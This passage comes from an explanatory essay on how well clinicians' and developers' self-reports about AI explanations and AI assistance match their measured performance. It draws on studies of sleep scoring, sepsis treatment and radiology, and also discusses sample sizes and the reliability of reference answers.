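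Most participants who engaged with the explanations found them useful, and five said that the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Across the interviews, Rollwagen and colleagues classified 32 comments about explanations as positive and four as negative. But participants accepted an average of 4.5 suggestions with explanations and 4.4 without. Their confidence was also nearly the same, at 5.8 and 5.7 out of 7. The questionnaires showed no difference in trust or in how well participants thought the system explained itself, so participants' questionnaire answers did not match what they said in the interviews.

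The reasons did change where participants looked. The share of viewing time they spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, and the share they spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants used the reasons as reassurance and relied on them instead of checking the plan themselves. They compare the reasons to "placebic" explanations, which raise trust because they look like a justification, regardless of their content.

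The reasons may have replaced a check that mattered, but extra text takes time to read, so some shift in gaze was inevitable. The planners also didn't need to study the plan for as long if they could see from the reason where to look. For example, they could easily verify overstaffing by counting the names on a shift. To find out whether the reasons replaced a check that mattered, the researchers would have had to include suggestions they knew were bad and count how many the planners accepted.

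In another part of the study, participants answered questions about forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need. Some versions showed the forecast's uncertainty as a shaded band. The band lowered participants' average confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 but did not significantly change how well they answered the questions common to all versions. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but many participants misread the band, judging the uncertainty by how high it reached instead of how wide it was, and their confidence was not significantly related to their performance.

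### Trust in the sleep laboratory

Kraft and colleagues asked eight professionals to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in recordings from a sleep clinic. An AI system suggested where arousals began. In some sessions the professionals saw only its suggestions, while in others they also saw its confidence and coloured points marking the signals behind each suggestion. They either had the AI's help from the start or marked the recording alone and then used the AI to check their work.

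The table compares what the scorers reported with what the researchers measured. The scores run from 0 to 1, and missed arousals and false marks both lower them. The reference answers here are markings of the kind on which the researchers had trained the AI:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 10 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Usefulness, out of 10 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
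| Scorers' result, AI as a later check | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| AI's own result on that recording | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Scorers' result, AI from the start | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| AI's own result on that recording | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Median time, AI as a later check | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Median time, AI from the start | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |

The scorers trusted the AI with explanations slightly more than they trusted their own unaided scoring, which they rated at 8.4. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when the AI served as a later check. They divided the scorers' result by the AI's, which gives 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. About half of the improvement arises because the AI did worse on the recording with explanations. Dividing by the AI's result is meant to adjust for harder recordings, but a recording that is hard for the AI may not be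 equally hard for people. Each condition used only one recording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explanations from differences between recordings.

Whether the AI helped also depends on the reference answer. When the researchers scored the later checks against markings like those in the training data, the average result rose from 0.42 without AI to 0.56 with it. Against a consensus of the eight scorers and the clinic's original markings, it was 0.57 with and without AI. The AI may have moved the scorers towards one clinic's way of marking without improving their agreement with the wider group.

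A specialist can trust the AI and still perform poorly with it, as one scorer did. Working alone, this person found 56 of the 76 arousals in the consensus but also marked 156 places where the consensus had none. After checking with the AI, the scorer found 75 of the 76 but made 236 false marks. That was the worst result of the eight, yet the scorer said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly.

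Kraft and colleagues call this misplaced trust. The remark was close to the truth in one sense, because the AI had found 73 of the 76 arousals, or 96%. But 137 of the AI's 210 marks were false by the same consensus. A scorer who agrees with a false mark gets no signal that it is false, so 95% could have been the scorer's honest impression. In a later session without explanations, the same scorer looked only at the places the AI had suggested, accepted nearly all of them, and came closer to the clinic's count of arousals than any other scorer. Trusting the AI this much worked well in that session because its suggestions for the recording were good.

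Another scorer said that work with the explained AI went much faster. When the AI helped from the start, this scorer was 1.5 times as fast with explanations as without them, but when the AI served as a later check, the scorer took about twice as long with explanations. The comment contrasted the system with manual scoring, so the scorer may have meant that the work was faster than without AI. The group's times are slightly biased against explanations, because the researchers required scorers to engage with them.

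Six of the eight specialists preferred to have the AI's help from the start, although their counts of arousals were generally closer to the clinic's when they used it as a later check. Their preference is understandable, because the later check took about twice as long. A hospital can learn something about workload from this preference, but little about which method produces better diagnoses.

### Software developers' sense of speed

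People can also misjudge a benefit that seems much easier to observe than the quality of a diagnosis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they regularly contributed to. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

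*IACDM* (2026), a paper on software development methods, describes a study in which developers expected AI to reduce their time on tasks by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards the developers still believed that it had made them 20% faster.

A reanalysis, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), shows that the slowdown is uncertain. METR's range for the effect is 2% to 39% more time, and a method better suited to small samples gives a range from just below zero to 42%. AI may therefore have made no difference to the programmers' speed. But a 20% speed-up is far outside both ranges, so the evidence that the programmers misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

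The finding applies to the tools of early 2025. In METR's follow-up late that year, programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% or 25% less time with AI, depending on the statistical summary. Only nine returned, and METR warns that selection may have affected the results. AI tools may now save programmers as much time as the first group believed, but that wouldn't show that programmers can tell whether AI saves them time.

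The trial measured speed and did not test explanations or medical decisions. It is relevant because the programmers knew their projects well, finished each task in a few hours and could time themselves. A doctor judging whether a list of factors improved one dose has none of these advantages.

### Why people misjudge the benefit

A programmer does each task once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long the same task would have taken the other way. Similarly, if the intensive care doctor reads the list and settles on 0.15, she can't observe the dose she would have chosen without the list. If she writes down 0.10 before she sees the advice, she can tell how far the recommendation and the list together moved her, but not what the list added.

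A specialist may not notice that an explanation influenced her, in which case she can't report it, however honest she is. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of radiography in which the format of an explanation changed how much clinicians relied on the AI, largely without their awareness.

The doctor does notice how easy the explanation was to read. People tend to take ease as a sign that something is true or useful, an effect that psychologists call fluency. In the first experiment with meals, participants found the photographs less demanding than the ingredient lists and preferred them, although their predictions were no better. For the same reason, a doctor can give a high rating to an easily read explanation for a wrong dose. An explanation that made her stop and recalculate might help her more but annoy her enough that she rates it lower.

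People's sense that they understand something is unreliable too. Most people believe they know how a flush toilet works until someone asks them to describe it step by step, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. All eight sleep scorers said that the explanations were completely understandable. They could see which signals the system had marked, but they could not tell from this how it combined dozens of signals into a suggestion. Overall, its most influential signals were breathing movements and pulse, whereas professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain recording. Some scorers noticed that the system relied on different data than they did.

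Asking scorers to predict the system's next suggestion would test their understanding better than asking them to rate it. But the experiments with meals suggest that people who can predict an AI well may not make good decisions with it.

Feedback could correct a doctor's impression of whether an explanation helped, but she gets little of it in rare cases, so her view depends on how helpful the explanation felt at the time. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people who were more confident in their performance performed worse. They also cite a study in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid the bias.

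Finally, specialists may praise explanations out of politeness, since they often give their ratings to the researchers who built the system, sometimes in the same room. In the scheduling study, an interviewer asked a leading question, whether the explanations had helped to improve trust in the AI, and the participant said yes. Politeness might also partly explain why the physicians in the simulated ward, who had just worked alongside a researcher playing the nurse, were much more positive about the explanations than the 86 doctors who prescribed at a computer. But the two groups saw different explanations, and neither experiment measured politeness.

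### What self-reports can show

It is still useful to ask specialists what they think. A performance score can show that an explanation failed but not why, and the people who used the explanation can often supply the reason. Several of the 86 intensive care doctors commented that the factors in the rankings didn't seem physiologically plausible, which is more useful to a developer than the average rating of about 2.

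The sleep scorers were just as specific. Six of the eight thought the marked intervals were too wide, and four wanted the system to make fewer doubtful suggestions. One noticed while looking at cases that the system had marked arousals in periods when the patient was awake, which the scoring rules don't allow. This error is at the edge of what the system was built to handle. In the scheduling study, a planner who had seen the uncertainty band asked what she was supposed to do with it. Others pointed out that a good plan has to account for colleagues' wishes, which the system did not include.

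Self-reports are also the most direct evidence of whether specialists want to use a tool. Seven of the eight sleep scorers would have adopted the system as it was or with small changes. Among the intensive care doctors, trainees rated their likelihood of using an AI system for sepsis at 2.6 out of 5, and senior doctors rated theirs at 2.2. The doctors also said that evidence from randomised trials would matter more to them than observational evidence. A hospital needs to know this before it buys a system, because an accurate tool won't help patients if doctors ignore it. Specialists' willingness to use a tool is a reason to test it properly, but it can't replace that testing.

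Accuracy scores don't measure some benefits. Marking arousals is repetitive work, and the scorers rated their enjoyment at 9.0 out of 10 with explanations and 7.0 without. Half of them said they had learned something new from the explanations. One found the display handy because it showed additional signals that didn't fit on the main screen. The scorers' own reports are the best evidence of their enjoyment, but researchers could test whether they learned anything by having them score a new recording without the AI.

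Reports about single cases also differ in whether they can be checked. One scorer described an arousal linked to leg movements that the AI had marked and the scorer had missed, and added that the AI was right. A colleague can check this against the recording. Another scorer said only that the explanations had influenced them positively, which gives a colleague nothing to check. If the intensive care doctor writes that the list made her notice that the system had left out pregnancy, her hospital can look at the list, the record and the dose she gave, whereas a rating of four out of five would show only that she was satisfied.

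## Weighing reported gains against measured performance

Suppose a group of hospitals gives its doctors AI recommendations with explanations and must decide whether to keep the explanations. It asks 50 specialists, and 40 of them (80%) say the explanations help them in unfamiliar cases. It also runs a trial of 2,000 decisions. Specialists decide correctly 85% of the time in the half where they see only the recommendation, and 86% of the time in the half where they also see an explanation. Only 30 of the decisions, 15 in each half, concern edge cases. Such conflicts between what specialists report and what trials measure are common.

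The specialists may still be right, because edge cases make up only 1.5% of the decisions in the trial. If explanations raised accuracy in those cases by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by just 0.3 points. The one-point overall gain is therefore compatible with a large benefit in edge cases, no benefit or serious harm. The gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 4 points better.

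The 30 edge-case decisions can't settle the matter either. If specialists got 9 of 15 right without explanations and 10 of 15 right with them, the gain would be 7 points, but the confidence interval would run from roughly 28 points worse to 41 points better. There is good evidence from the trial that explanations make little difference to the average decision, and from the survey that most specialists believe explanations help them in unfamiliar cases. It is still unknown whether they are right.

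### How much a report should change a belief

When a specialist reports that explanations helped, the hospitals should ask how often specialists would say so even if explanations had not helped. Suppose the hospitals think there is a 40% chance that explanations improve decisions in unfamiliar cases, and that 80% of specialists would report a benefit if there were one. If 70% would report a benefit even if there were none, Bayes' rule implies that one favourable report should raise the hospitals' estimate from 40% to only 43%. If only 20% would, the estimate should rise to 73%.

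A starting point of 40% roughly matches past results. Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments in which measures such as explanations improved appropriate reliance, five in which they made it worse and six in which they had no clear effect, though most of these experiments used novices.

The rate of mistaken reports is harder to estimate, but it seems to be high. For example, when the clinicians choosing antidepressants received correct advice, they found it about as helpful with a placebo explanation as with one that listed real factors. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 20 of the 22 studies that explicitly measured clinical usefulness, usually by asking clinicians, had positive results and the other two had mixed ones. But about a third of the studies that measured decisions found no clear benefit. The two sets of studies only partly overlap, and an explanation can be useful without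 making decisions more accurate. Still, a measure that almost never gives a negative result can't do much to separate good explanations from bad ones.

Forty favourable reports are not forty independent pieces of evidence, because the specialists may all have liked the explanations for the same reason, such as that they were easy to read. In that case, asking another 500 would show more precisely how many liked them, but not whether their decisions had improved. The hospitals could learn more by showing some specialists a placebo explanation and asking them the same question. If 75% said the placebo had helped, the 80% who said the same of the real explanations would be much weaker evidence that those explanations worked.

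Specific reports that a colleague can check deserve more weight, because specialists would seldom make them by mistake.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

People often use evidence for one claim to support a more ambitious one. The table separates five claims about explanations:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Experience: specialists find explanations clear or helpful | Ratings and interviews | Developers' own impressions |
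| Use: specialists read them | Eye tracking, or records of what specialists opened | High ratings |
| Reliance: explanations change what specialists do | Decisions on the same advice with and without an explanation | Time spent looking at the explanation |
| Decision quality: explanations improve decisions | The same comparison, scored against reference answers, with right and wrong advice apart | More agreement with the AI |
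| Outcomes: patients do better | A trial that follows patients | Better scores on written cases |

*DR. INFO at the Point of Care (2026)* describes a five-day pilot of an AI assistant with 29 doctors and medical students. The 16 who completed the final evaluation gave it a net promoter score of 81.2, which is the percentage who would strongly recommend it minus the percentage who would not. The paper also gives a cautious score of 44.8, which counts the 13 missing participants as neutral. If all 13 had been critics, the score would have been zero. The paper notes that nobody independently checked the assistant's answers, and it rightly presents its findings only as physicians' perceptions.

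In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot (2026)*, clinicians valued an AI system's explanations more than its predictions. Eight participants from a kidney department were 10 percentage points more accurate with the system than without it, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.619). The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 30 points to a gain of about 50. The system was wrong on only two of the department's ten test cases, so participants had little wrong advice to catch. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the clinicians' favourable view.

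Ud Din and colleagues found that 21 of the 51 studies they reviewed measured what clinicians thought of explanations, or had a few specialists inspect them, without testing whether the explanations changed diagnoses. Only four took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and the reviewers found almost no evidence on patient outcomes. Only one study both randomly assigned participants to separate groups and calculated its sample size in advance. Its 118 participants were not experts, and its main results concerned understanding, trust and satisfaction. The reviewers suggest that surveys may be enough when developers are exploring what clinicians need, but that controlled experiments should come before deployment.

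### Why edge cases need large studies

Suppose specialists reject 60% of wrong recommendations in edge cases without explanations, and researchers want to find out whether explanations raise this to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if explanations make no difference. The number of wrong recommendations that each group must judge is approximately:

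n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.75, while 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 decisions per group. If each specialist judges two wrong recommendations, each group needs 75 specialists. Detecting a rise to only 65% would require about 1,470 decisions per group.

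The formula assumes independent decisions, but a sceptical specialist may reject both wrong recommendations and a trusting one may accept both. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per specialist and r is the correlation between them. With two decisions each, a correlation of 0.1 raises the requirement from 75 specialists to 83, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 105.

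Giving each specialist more cases helps less than it seems to. With six wrong recommendations each, 25 specialists per group would be enough if their decisions were independent, but a correlation of 0.4 between each specialist's decisions would raise that number to 75. The cases also need to vary, because a study in which every specialist judges the same two wrong recommendations shows little about edge cases in general.

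Most studies of explanations are far too small for this. The median number of clinicians per study in Ud Din and colleagues' review is 10. With that many, each clinician would have to judge 15 wrong recommendations in edge cases with explanations and another 15 without, and more once correlation is taken into account.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems? (2026)* tests systems that base their recommendations on features people can recognise. Simulations showed that the researchers needed 340 participants, 85 in each of four groups, to detect a small effect that depended on whether the AI was right. In their second study they excluded 209 of 551 participants, and 143 of those excluded had no AI support. The people left in that group may therefore have differed from those left in the others, which could make comparisons between the groups misleading even in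 a large study.

### Finding enough wrong recommendations

In ordinary work, wrong advice in edge cases is rare. If it occurs in 2% of cases, researchers need about 7,500 cases per group to obtain 150 wrong recommendations. They can reduce that number by adding such cases on purpose:

| Share of cases with wrong advice in an edge case | Cases per group | Cases per specialist, to include two |
|---|---|---|
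| 2% | 7,500 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 20 |
| 33% | 450 | 6 |

Specialists may become more vigilant when a test includes many wrong recommendations. Someone who has just seen two absurd recommendations in six cases will probably read the next one more carefully than she would on a ward where the system is usually right. Researchers can adjust the results for how often wrong advice occurs in practice, but they can't work out how the specialists would have behaved if it had been rare. Adding many routine cases makes the test more realistic but also more expensive.

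When the system's own mistakes are too rare, researchers can plant errors, which also ensures that they know which recommendations are wrong. But they then have to write the explanations for those errors too. A real system that overlooks pregnancy might list factors that look normal, while a researcher inventing a bad dose might attach a list that makes the mistake easier or harder to see. It is better to use mistakes the system actually made on past patients, with the explanations it produced at the time. Planting errors in the care of real patients would be dangerous unless somebody reliably intercepted them.

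Simulation avoids danger to patients but takes a lot of specialists' time. In the simulated intensive care ward, each session took about an hour. The 38 physicians judged 76 unsafe doses, about half of what each group in a two-group comparison would need. At the same rate, that comparison would take 150 physicians and about 150 hours of their time. Festor and colleagues point out that intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose. In the simulation, physicians had to choose a dose and made only one decision per patient, so they couldn't correct a mistake if the patient got worse.

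Nagendran and colleagues estimate that a study separating the effects of the different explanations in the simulated ward would have needed at least ten groups, and so even more people. They think an experiment in a real hospital would need a prohibitively large sample because conditions there are so hard to standardise.

Hospital records already contain many real cases, including every one in which a doctor overrode a recommendation. If 2% of the 117,063 scans in the study of pulmonary embolism were edge cases with wrong advice, that would be about 2,300 examples. But the records don't show what would have happened if the doctor had followed the advice. Doctors may also override it more often for their sickest patients, which would make overrides look harmful even if they saved lives. And if a radiologist dismisses a suspicious mark and orders no biopsy, nobody may learn for years whether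 the AI was right.

The hospital group could make its logs more useful by randomly choosing which cases come with an explanation. Cases with and without explanations would then be otherwise similar, so any difference in later outcomes would be easier to interpret. Someone would still have to find the edge cases and establish the right answers.

### An experiment on complex sepsis cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) built an experiment entirely from difficult cases. Their AI system recommends a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They first checked it against the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that its recommendations were better overall than the clinicians' decisions. Its advantage was significantly smaller in complex cases under two of four definitions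 of complexity. Even with that many patients, they couldn't tell whether the system was worse than the clinicians in those cases.

A group of 228 US critical care physicians then chose treatments for up to six complex patients described in writing. Each physician made one randomly chosen decision without AI. For the others, they saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

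| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation scored 56.3%, while the recommendation itself scored 31.8%, a gap that Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise. This gap doesn't show that physicians used the advice well, because they could have expected to score about 47% by ignoring it. Comparing them with unaided physicians is more informative, and that 9-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The study of 228 specialists therefore couldn't establish whether even the most successful form of advice helped.

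Physicians who saw recommendations chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians, and these treatments were often good. Sivaraman and colleagues interpret this as physicians adapting poor advice into better plans. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it would not have been visible if the study had recorded only whether physicians accepted the recommendation.

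In this experiment, the physicians' comments matched their scores. In the group that saw options to avoid, 23 participants said they would rather see what to do, and this group chose the fewest best-rated treatments. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them were in the group that saw a single recommendation. Thinking harder could plausibly explain that group's better results, although the evidence comes from very few people. The experiment compared forms of advice and didn't test whether an explanation helped.

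### When experts dispute the right answer

The sample-size calculation assumes that researchers know which recommendations are wrong. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, show that this assumption can be doubtful. For 11 months they observed managers in a US hospital's radiology department evaluating five AI tools. Developers had reported high accuracy for all five, but none met expectations when the department tried them. One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Its developers reported a score of 0.989, where 1 is perfect, yet its answers often differed from those of the hospital's experts.

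As the managers looked for the cause, they began to doubt the experts' answers too. Radiologists use several standards for bone age and disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. Further tests can do little to settle who is right. AI researchers call such reference answers "ground truth". *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* notes that the term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it can mean a measurement taken on the ground instead of an interpretation of a distant image. A radiologist's opinion of an X-ray is another interpretation of the same image rather than a measurement in that sense.

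A disappointing test result may reflect a poor tool or a poor reference answer. The developers of a mammography tool had used biopsy results, while the hospital's pilot relied mainly on one radiologist's opinion. Lebovitz and colleagues also report that the experts who provided reference answers for this tool worked without patients' earlier images. Radiologists would consider it malpractice to ignore those images in ordinary work, so the reference answers may have been worse than the same experts' normal diagnoses.

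Errors in the reference answers distort measures of over-reliance in particular. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no edge cases, the AI is wrong in 300 and the reference answer is wrong in 150, independently of each other. The AI and the reference answer disagree in 360 cases, but the AI is right in 105 of these, or 29%. A study using these reference answers would count those 105 correct recommendations as mistakes and treat a specialist who followed one as over-reliant.

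This also makes a real improvement harder to detect. Suppose explanations raise the rejection of truly wrong advice from 60% to 75%, while specialists continue to reject 10% of right advice. The measured rate would rise from about 45% to 56%, and researchers would need about 340 decisions per group instead of 150 to detect the increase. Any mistakes that the experts and the AI share would still count as right answers.

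Better reference answers take more testing and time to obtain. For breast cancer, professional standards call for biopsies, further imaging or long-term records, and one manager said it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong. Biopsies are also most common for patients whose scans look suspicious, so patients whose cancer both the specialist and the AI missed may never have one. Researchers can discard the cases on which experts disagree, but this may remove many of the unfamiliar cases.

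In sepsis, even a long follow-up doesn't reveal the best dose for a particular patient. Festor and colleagues therefore used only extreme doses as their unsafe examples and had independent specialists check them. Their findings are fairly firm for gross errors but don't cover moderate ones. Sivaraman and colleagues graded all the possible treatments, which let them study subtler mistakes but made the results depend on five experts' opinions. Between them, unaided physicians chose an average of nearly eight different treatments per case, so some decisions the panel rated lower may have been reasonable disagreements.

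Researchers can make such results more credible by reporting how much the panel agreed and whether the findings hold without any one expert. They can also check whether specialists looked for the relevant facts, such as a recent lactate result or an earlier scan. A hospital may not need a perfect reference answer to decide on a tool. The managers whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed continued with the tool for measuring brain tumours despite its errors, because they thought their current method was worse.

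### What a good study would report

To find out whether its specialists are right, the group of hospitals could run a study with 20 cases per person, including two edge cases in which the AI had really been wrong. It would need between 75 and 105 specialists in each group, depending on how strongly their decisions correlate. The report should include:

- First and final answers, so that readers can see which mistakes specialists corrected and which right answers they gave up. A smaller group should see the advice immediately, because committing to an answer first may change how people respond.
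- Results for right and wrong advice separately.
- Results for routine and edge cases separately, with a note of whether each case was new to the specialist, the system or both.
- A group that receives the same advice without explanations. *Evaluating Explainability (2025)* proposes having users do a task with and without an explanation, which should make them more accurate or faster. Speed alone is a risky measure, since specialists can also save time by not checking wrong advice.
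- Specialists' opinions of each explanation next to their decisions on the same cases. If they say that explanations helped them about as often when they accepted wrong advice as when they rejected it, their reports are a poor guide to the quality of their decisions.

The specialists who reported a benefit may be right. If those with explanations rejected 75% of wrong recommendations in edge cases, compared with 60% without, and followed correct ones just as often, the original trial would have missed a real benefit because it included so few edge cases. But if explanations made specialists follow more of both right and wrong advice, the 80% figure would mean that they felt helped while accepting more mistakes. Until the hospitals know which is true, they can keep the explanations because their specialists want them, but they shouldn't give up any other safeguard, such as a call to a senior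 colleague, because of the survey.
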